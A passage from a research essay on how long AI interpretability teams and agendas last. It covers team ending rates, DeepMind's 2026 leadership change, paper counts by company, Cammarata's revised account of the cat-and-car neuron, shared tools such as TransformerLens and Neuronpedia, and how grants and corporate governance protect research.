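The usual remedy is to choose a date, list every team that existed then and follow all of them. Excluding universities, the table has four programs that were certainly active in January 2024, at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo. The first three have since run for a combined 8.8 team-years without ending, while Apollo's ran for about 1.3 more years before it stopped. The rate is therefore one ending in 10.1 team-years, or 0.10 per team-year. This is the fairest of these estimates for interpretability, although it would still miss a team that closed before anyone wrote about it.

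The estimated rate of endings is also very imprecise. If endings happen at random at a steady rate, one ending in 10.1 team-years is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any true rate from 0.0025 to 0.55 per team-year, which means average team lifetimes from less than two years to several centuries. The three OpenAI endings are hardly more informative. They fit any rate from about 0.13 to 1.8, or average lifetimes between seven months and eight years. Even that range is too narrow, because it assumes the endings were independent, and the same few executives may have been behind all of them.

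The numbers can't show whether programs are more likely to last at companies than at nonprofits. The only one of the four programs that ended, Apollo's, was at a nonprofit, but if one had to end and all four were equally likely to, there was a one in four chance it would be Apollo's. The numbers also can't show whether endings are becoming more common, or whether new teams are more likely to end than old ones.

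Counting agendas instead of teams changes the result for the same four programs. The Google DeepMind and Anthropic teams changed their goals and only Apollo's closed, so in this small group a change of agenda was more common than a closure.

### Google's change of leadership

On August 5, 2026, Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. He is responsible for Gemini, frontier AI research, and the app and developer teams, according to staff memos from Pichai and Hassabis that Google published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Jeff Dean, who had been chief scientist, left the same day with three other senior researchers to start a company called Discovery Loop.

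It is too early to say how this will affect interpretability. Neither memo mentions the subject, and no effect on Nanda's team has been documented as of early December. Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, cited a person with direct knowledge who expected Kavukcuoglu to make Gemini more product-oriented. That might reduce support for basic research, but it might also increase demand for people who can find out why a product misbehaves. The team had already moved toward such work in December 2025, so more practical papers in 2027 would not by themselves show that the new leadership had an effect.

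DeepMind was already losing staff before August, which makes an effect harder to isolate. Alex Turner, a safety researcher whose recent work included steering Gemini's behavior, resigned in June over Google's agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon, Nolan reports. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August, 25% went to Anthropic, according to Zeki Data figures cited by Nolan. An interpretability researcher who made that move might well stay in the field, but DeepMind's team would be smaller.

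Estimates of departures from DeepMind's AlphaFold group vary widely by source. The Next Web's *DeepMind won a Nobel for AlphaFold. Then it broke up the team*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that nearly a quarter of the original authors had left the company. A month later, Zeki found that 13 of the 29 named authors (45%) had left. The two counts may cover different periods or different lists of people. Pushmeet Kohli, a research vice president, said that DeepMind's strategy of taking on grand challenges had "evolved", so the group broke up because of a change of plan that came before the change of leadership.

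A fair test of the August change needs a baseline from before it. The *Shallow Review* lists 14 safety publications from Google DeepMind for the year to November 2025, including five by members of the interpretability team. Anyone could follow those authors by name and check whether they still publish about Gemini as well as the open-weight Gemma models. Papers from autumn 2026 will reveal little about the effect of the change, because the researchers began most of them under Hassabis and DeepMind may hold sensitive ones for six months. The first useful evidence should come in 2027, and the two-year check in the table is due in August 2028.

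### Counting papers by host

Papers are easier to count than teams, and several groups have counted them. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They classified 19 of these (24%) as mechanistic interpretability, more than in any other category except research on improving human feedback.

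Elsewhere in the same paper, Delaney and his coauthors credit Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers. They had corrected the dataset after finding errors in their code, so the 17 may be left over from an earlier version. Either total suggests that interpretability research at companies depended heavily on Anthropic. They thought this might have more to do with Anthropic's values and history than with commercial incentives that would apply to any AI company.

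But Anthropic's lead was partly due to the method. Arthur Conmy of DeepMind's interpretability team commented on a forum post about the study (Stein-Perlman, 2024, *IAPS*) that the data missed about half of his team's output. He listed three missing papers, two blog posts that he considered as good as some of the Anthropic items, and two more papers that would count under a broad definition. Adding all seven would reduce Anthropic's share from 71% (12 of 17) to 50% (12 of 24).

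Delaney replied that neither of the study's searches had found most of these papers. One search looked for certain words in the titles of preprints, and the other followed links from company websites. The study also included Anthropic's short *Circuits Updates* because Anthropic's website called them papers. Delaney declined to add Conmy's list, since correcting the count for only one company would make the comparison less consistent. That was reasonable, but it means the study's counts depend on how companies label and advertise their research as well as on how much they do.

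Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared safety and reliability research at five companies and six American universities in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. This category is much wider than interpretability and includes subjects such as bias and misinformation. The researchers found 795 papers from the universities and 383 from the companies between January 2020 and March 2025. They also divided credit for each paper among its authors, so if two of four authors worked at OpenAI, the company received half a paper. This reduced the universities' total to 438 and the companies' to 255.

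The six universities published more, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for their safety research than any one of them. Strauss and colleagues also saw signs that many institutions published less generative AI research of all kinds in 2024 than in 2023, and that output fell especially steeply at Google DeepMind. The apparent drop came before the Financial Times reported DeepMind's stricter publication rules. The six universities do not include Northeastern, Harvard or any university outside the United States, so the comparison leaves out much of the academic interpretability research in the table.

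The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues gives a more recent impression, though not a proper count. Of its 27 authors, six work at least partly for a smaller company called Martian, and only Belinda Li, who is at both MIT and Anthropic, lists any of the three big developers as an employer. The 2025 review had 29 authors, five of them at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Survey authors tend to invite people they know, so these numbers don't establish that the big companies are withdrawing. But they show that a large group of researchers can now cover the whole field with hardly anyone from those companies.

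Paper counts by subject can help track research agendas. For the year to November 2025, Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* lists 44 papers on sparse coding, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, and three on pragmatic interpretability. DeepMind's team had made autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025. The counts exaggerate the contrast, because some of the 44 papers were surely under way by then and DeepMind did not announce its pragmatic program until after the period ended. Even so, one leading team's change of priorities had not stopped the rest of the field from publishing on sparse coding.

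None of these counts can show how long a team lasts, since a team can publish old work after it closes or go a year without publishing while still working. The yearly review comes closest to the record this would require. Shallow Review's *Methodology* describes one list for organizations and agendas that are active but have published nothing that year, and another, called the "Graveyard", for those known to be inactive. The reviewers checked most of these cases with the people involved. However, they redraw their categories every year, and one agenda can cover several organizations. To measure how long teams last, someone would have to keep a fixed list of them and ask each one every year whether it still exists, who works there and what they are trying to find out.

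## What outlasts a team, and what protects the work

A record of that kind would still miss research that someone resumes years later at another organization. In 2020, while at OpenAI, Nick Cammarata helped make one neuron famous. In October 2026, at Goodfire, he returned to it and explained it differently. He could do this only because others had kept the model and the original findings public.

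### One neuron, six years apart

One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Examples like it persuaded many researchers that they had to separate the concepts mixed together in a network's neurons before they could study the network.

Cammarata also started OpenAI's 2023 project to have GPT-4 explain the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. To score an explanation, a model used it alone to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each piece of text. An explanation scored well if the predictions matched the real activations. By the project's most generous measure, 1.7% of the neurons passed, or about 5,200 out of 307,200. Cammarata left OpenAI the same year, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cea mai nouă teorie despre „neuronii” IA influențează temerile că ar putea*. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him as saying he had walked away from interpretability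 "pessimistic".

At Goodfire, Cammarata looked again at the images that most strongly activate the cat-and-car neuron to see what they had in common. He now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames and the corner of a pool table, but not to a snail's shell or the face of a dobermann. The label "V shape" could fit many pictures, so the images that don't activate the neuron are better evidence than the ones that do. On October 30 he revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

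Cammarata also withdrew the other well-known example from 2020, in which the network seemed to store its car feature among neurons for dogs. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination. It was the only such circuit he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example, so an influential claim had rested on a single case for six years.

His replacement theory is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns to detect one thing during training and then related things. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". To test the idea, he retrained InceptionV1 and watched its most confusing neurons develop. He also trained an improved version at sizes that differed by a factor of 300. The small networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for particular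 kinds.

His figures for language models come from different tests:

| Year | Model | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons whose written explanation predicted their activations well enough | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Alibaba model | Neuron "poles" with one main job | About 90% |

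A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's activity. In Qwen3-32B, another 7% or so of poles had two related functions, and Cammarata did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that the first and last rows, which some readers compared, do not measure the same thing. The second row, from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, is a fairer comparison because it at least uses the same model. A random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference. But the standard changed along with the tools, from predicting activations to judging whether a neuron has one main meaning, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of the gain came from each. Cammarata himself warns that the number depends on how many weak activations someone includes and what they count as one thing.

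Neel Nanda objected to that last point. IBTimes UK reports that he found the work interesting but thought Cammarata had defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely. Several of the examples still looked to him like neurons with more than one meaning, and he did not think the work significantly changed the overall picture.

Nanda also worries about completeness. Someone might understand a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks, yet miss that the two together form part of a dangerous plan. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups. Cammarata expects the work to get easier, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbors could mean. He calls the strongest form of this hope highly speculative, and Nanda's objection seems to me harder to answer.

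Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), partly addresses the complaint about loose definitions. It studied a newer open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, so the model's predictions depend mostly on strong activations. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which is easier than telling apart two similar passages.

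In a harder test, the researchers removed a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description alone. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage they considered repairable. Nanda's worry about completeness still applies to the remaining 27%. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several meanings.

Researchers at Anthropic soon tested the idea on a different model, Llama 3.1 8B. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what its neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron is activated by text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and text about the author of the fourth Gospel. These triggers look unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time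 or less. This supports Cammarata, though a neuron could still add unrelated concepts at different times.

### What made the return possible

Cammarata did not need OpenAI's permission for any of this. Google had released InceptionV1, and OpenAI had released GPT-2 XL in 2019. The 2020 article and its pictures were still online. The idea of offshoots came from a subsection of the 2021 paper on multimodal neurons that he says everyone had forgotten.

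Some of what he needed was new, including Goodfire's funding for many months of work and AI agents that could run far more experiments than a person could in 2020. He also knew the original evidence unusually well. Others could have looked at the same pictures at any time in those six years, but apparently none published the V-shape explanation.

Someone who helped build OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4 and then left the company could not return to the work in the same way. If they came to doubt what a feature meant, they could reread the paper and look at the public examples, but only OpenAI could run a new experiment.

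### Papers, code and hosted tools

Papers need the least upkeep. Distill stopped publishing in 2021, yet anyone can still read its articles. A detailed paper can also let another company reproduce a method. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* rebuilt part of an Anthropic technique using Anthropic's explanation of the method but none of its models. It trained cross-layer transcoders, networks that read a model's activations at one layer and help predict the outputs of that layer and later ones. The training used GPT-2 Small and 100 million tokens of public text, and produced 589,824 features across the model's 12 layers.

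Code ages faster, because it depends on other software. Researchers at Google, including Chris Olah, built Lucid, a library for making pictures of what activates a neuron. Lucid works with TensorFlow 1, a version of Google's machine learning software that the company replaced in 2019. Volunteers maintain Lucid but offer little support. In another project, Lucent, volunteers rewrote Lucid's main functions for PyTorch, which most researchers now use.

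Nanda wrote the TransformerLens library after he left Anthropic, and modeled it partly on Garcon, the company's internal tool. It lets researchers read and change activations in many open-weight language models. Nanda later handed it over, and Bryce Meyer now maintains it with help from outside contributors. The library brought part of Anthropic's way of working to people who never had access to Garcon. Someone still has to adapt it whenever developers change how they build their models.

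Trained features remain usable as long as their files survive, but they apply only to the model they were trained on. Gemma Scope will therefore remain useful for studying the Gemma models it was trained on, even as those models become outdated. OpenAI released autoencoders for GPT-2 Small with the public code for its 2024 autoencoder paper, but did not release the largest one, which was trained on GPT-4.

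Each new model needs newly trained features, and often someone other than a company trains them. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features and circuits, lists five collections by one researcher, David Chanin, covering models such as Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. It also hosts work from Alibaba, Fudan University, Goodfire and OpenAI, including the circuits from Leo Gao's weight-sparse models. If OpenAI closed Gao's project, people could still examine those circuits.

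Neuronpedia also hosts older work. One page shows one of 49,152 features that Joseph Bloom trained on a single layer of GPT-2 Small. GPT-4o mini labeled the feature "terms related to job positions and work responsibilities" using a method from Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI, so part of that project is still in use on a site that OpenAI doesn't run.

Hosted tools are the most convenient and the easiest to lose, since somebody has to keep paying for servers. In 2020, OpenAI opened Microscope, a website with pictures of the neurons in eight image models. Only OpenAI can keep the site running, but other people can recreate the pictures because the models are public. Neuronpedia is better protected. Its founder, Johnny Lin, made its code public in 2025, so another group could set up a copy if his organization, Decode Research, ran out of donations.

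| Resource | Who maintains it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Microscope | OpenAI | OpenAI's willingness to host it |
| Lucid | Volunteers | An old version of TensorFlow |
| OpenAI's autoencoder code | OpenAI | Interest in GPT-2 Small, since the GPT-4 autoencoder is private |
| Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind | Interest in the Gemma models it covers |
| TransformerLens | Bryce Meyer and contributors | Someone to add new models |
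| Neuronpedia | Johnny Lin and Decode Research | Donations and servers |

Most of these resources began with researchers who worked, or had worked, at a large AI company. But a few individuals now maintain several of them, and losing one of those people could do as much harm as a reorganization.

### Grants and fellowships

Open release protects results, but researchers still need money to work with them, and AI companies have sometimes provided it. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in Superalignment grants, together with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Universities, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and OpenAI included interpretability among its suggested subjects. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half for living costs and half for research and computing.

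The Superalignment team's whole grant program was about as large as the government grant behind the National Deep Inference Fabric. It spread the work to people whom OpenAI could not reassign, and money already paid to a university was safe from a later reorganization. But applications closed in February 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team three months later. A student on a fellowship would have spent most of the year without the team that had created it. Grant holders hoping for a renewal also lost the people at OpenAI most likely to argue for one.

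A company can also invest in an outside group. When Anthropic joined Goodfire's 2025 funding round, Dario Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making AI models understandable, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). An investment can last longer than a grant, but investors expect a return.

Fellowships support people who are new to a field and may not have a permanent job in it. Jasmine Shone studied neurons through the Anthropic Fellows Program, which pays outside researchers to spend several months working on safety projects with Anthropic's staff. In 2025 two other fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, led development of a public version of Anthropic's circuit-tracing tools. Both projects used open-weight models, so other people can continue them after the fellowships end.

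Shone's project also shows that a fellowship can keep an approach going after a company has mostly moved on from it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether single neurons are useful for safety. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did. They also helped show that most of the tested "unlearning" methods, which are meant to delete dangerous knowledge, seem only to hide it. Nanda had raised the same possibility about the model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

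A few months is enough for a study like this but not for a ten-year program. Fellows also usually work on questions that interest their mentors, so if a mentor changes direction, the next group of fellows probably will too. A company that hires the best fellows can then assign them to whatever work it needs done.

### Public money and outside access

Government grants pay for a particular project, which company funding usually does not. A professor with a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF) needs the agency's approval to change the project's objectives or scope. While the grant lasts, this requirement protects the research agenda from a dean who wants quicker results and, to some extent, from a professor who has second thoughts. But in 2025, NSF terminated grants it had already awarded.

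Having several funders reduces that danger. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million that combined government money with support from charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon. No single company can end such a fund by changing its strategy. But researchers who want to criticize Anthropic's methods might hesitate to apply to a fund that Anthropic supports.

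Even well-funded outsiders need the owner's permission to access a closed model. OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors let them examine its models, so some of this work could continue if the company reorganized its own interpretability team. But assessors mostly look for faults in current models. An assessor hired to find safety problems would have a hard time justifying a study of how GPT-6 represents the days of the week, and would lose access when the contract ended.

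Old models remain useful for research too, as Cammarata's return to GPT-2 XL shows. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Someone at Anthropic could therefore return to a question about Claude 3 Sonnet years from now, if the company also keeps software that can run it, but outsiders would still need permission. A promise to release the weights of models once they are too old to be commercially or strategically sensitive would protect much more research, though a company could reasonably worry that even an old model might help someone do harm.

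### Whether governance protects an agenda

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to keep the company working toward its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. It is one of the more serious attempts to stop commercial pressure from taking over an AI company. Its trustees cannot directly own Anthropic stock, and they elect a majority of the board. According to Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, a company controlled by the founders holds a majority of votes on almost everything else.

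That gives the trustees real power over who runs the company but very little over an interpretability researcher's daily work. They choose directors, the directors oversee the chief executive, and managers several levels further down decide whether to study circuits or build monitors. The trustees could remove directors who neglected safety, but the decision by Jack Lindsey's team to stop trying to explain every part of a model would give them little reason to. Monitors that catch dangerous behavior within 18 months also serve the company's purpose, and a trustee who expects extremely powerful AI soon might even insist on the change.

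OpenAI had a similar arrangement when it dissolved its Superalignment team. A nonprofit board controlled the company and had a duty to its mission of benefiting humanity. The board could let executives spread the team's work across other groups without abandoning that mission, and OpenAI argued that spreading the work this way would help.

More specific promises have not always lasted either. From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training or deployment if its models became dangerous faster than it could put safeguards in place. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitments to pause unilaterally. The board could change the policy after consulting the trust, so it could do this without breaking any rule. Anthropic did postpone its next major training run later that year to work on security and alignment, which suggests that its leaders still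 took the danger seriously. But that delay was voluntary, and they could decide differently next time.

If a company can withdraw a prominent public promise to pause, it could presumably withdraw a promise to fund one research program, since far fewer people would notice. A stronger arrangement would put several years of money in an independent fund, specify the research questions it supports, and let only outside scientists change them. It would also need to guarantee access to the company's models, because with money alone the researchers could study only open models.

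One problem with such a fund is that someone would have to choose the questions in advance. In 2023, many specialists would probably have chosen sparse autoencoders and superposition. A ten-year guarantee would have protected that work from managers, but also made it harder to act on DeepMind's failed predictions or on Cammarata's second look at the cat-and-car neuron.
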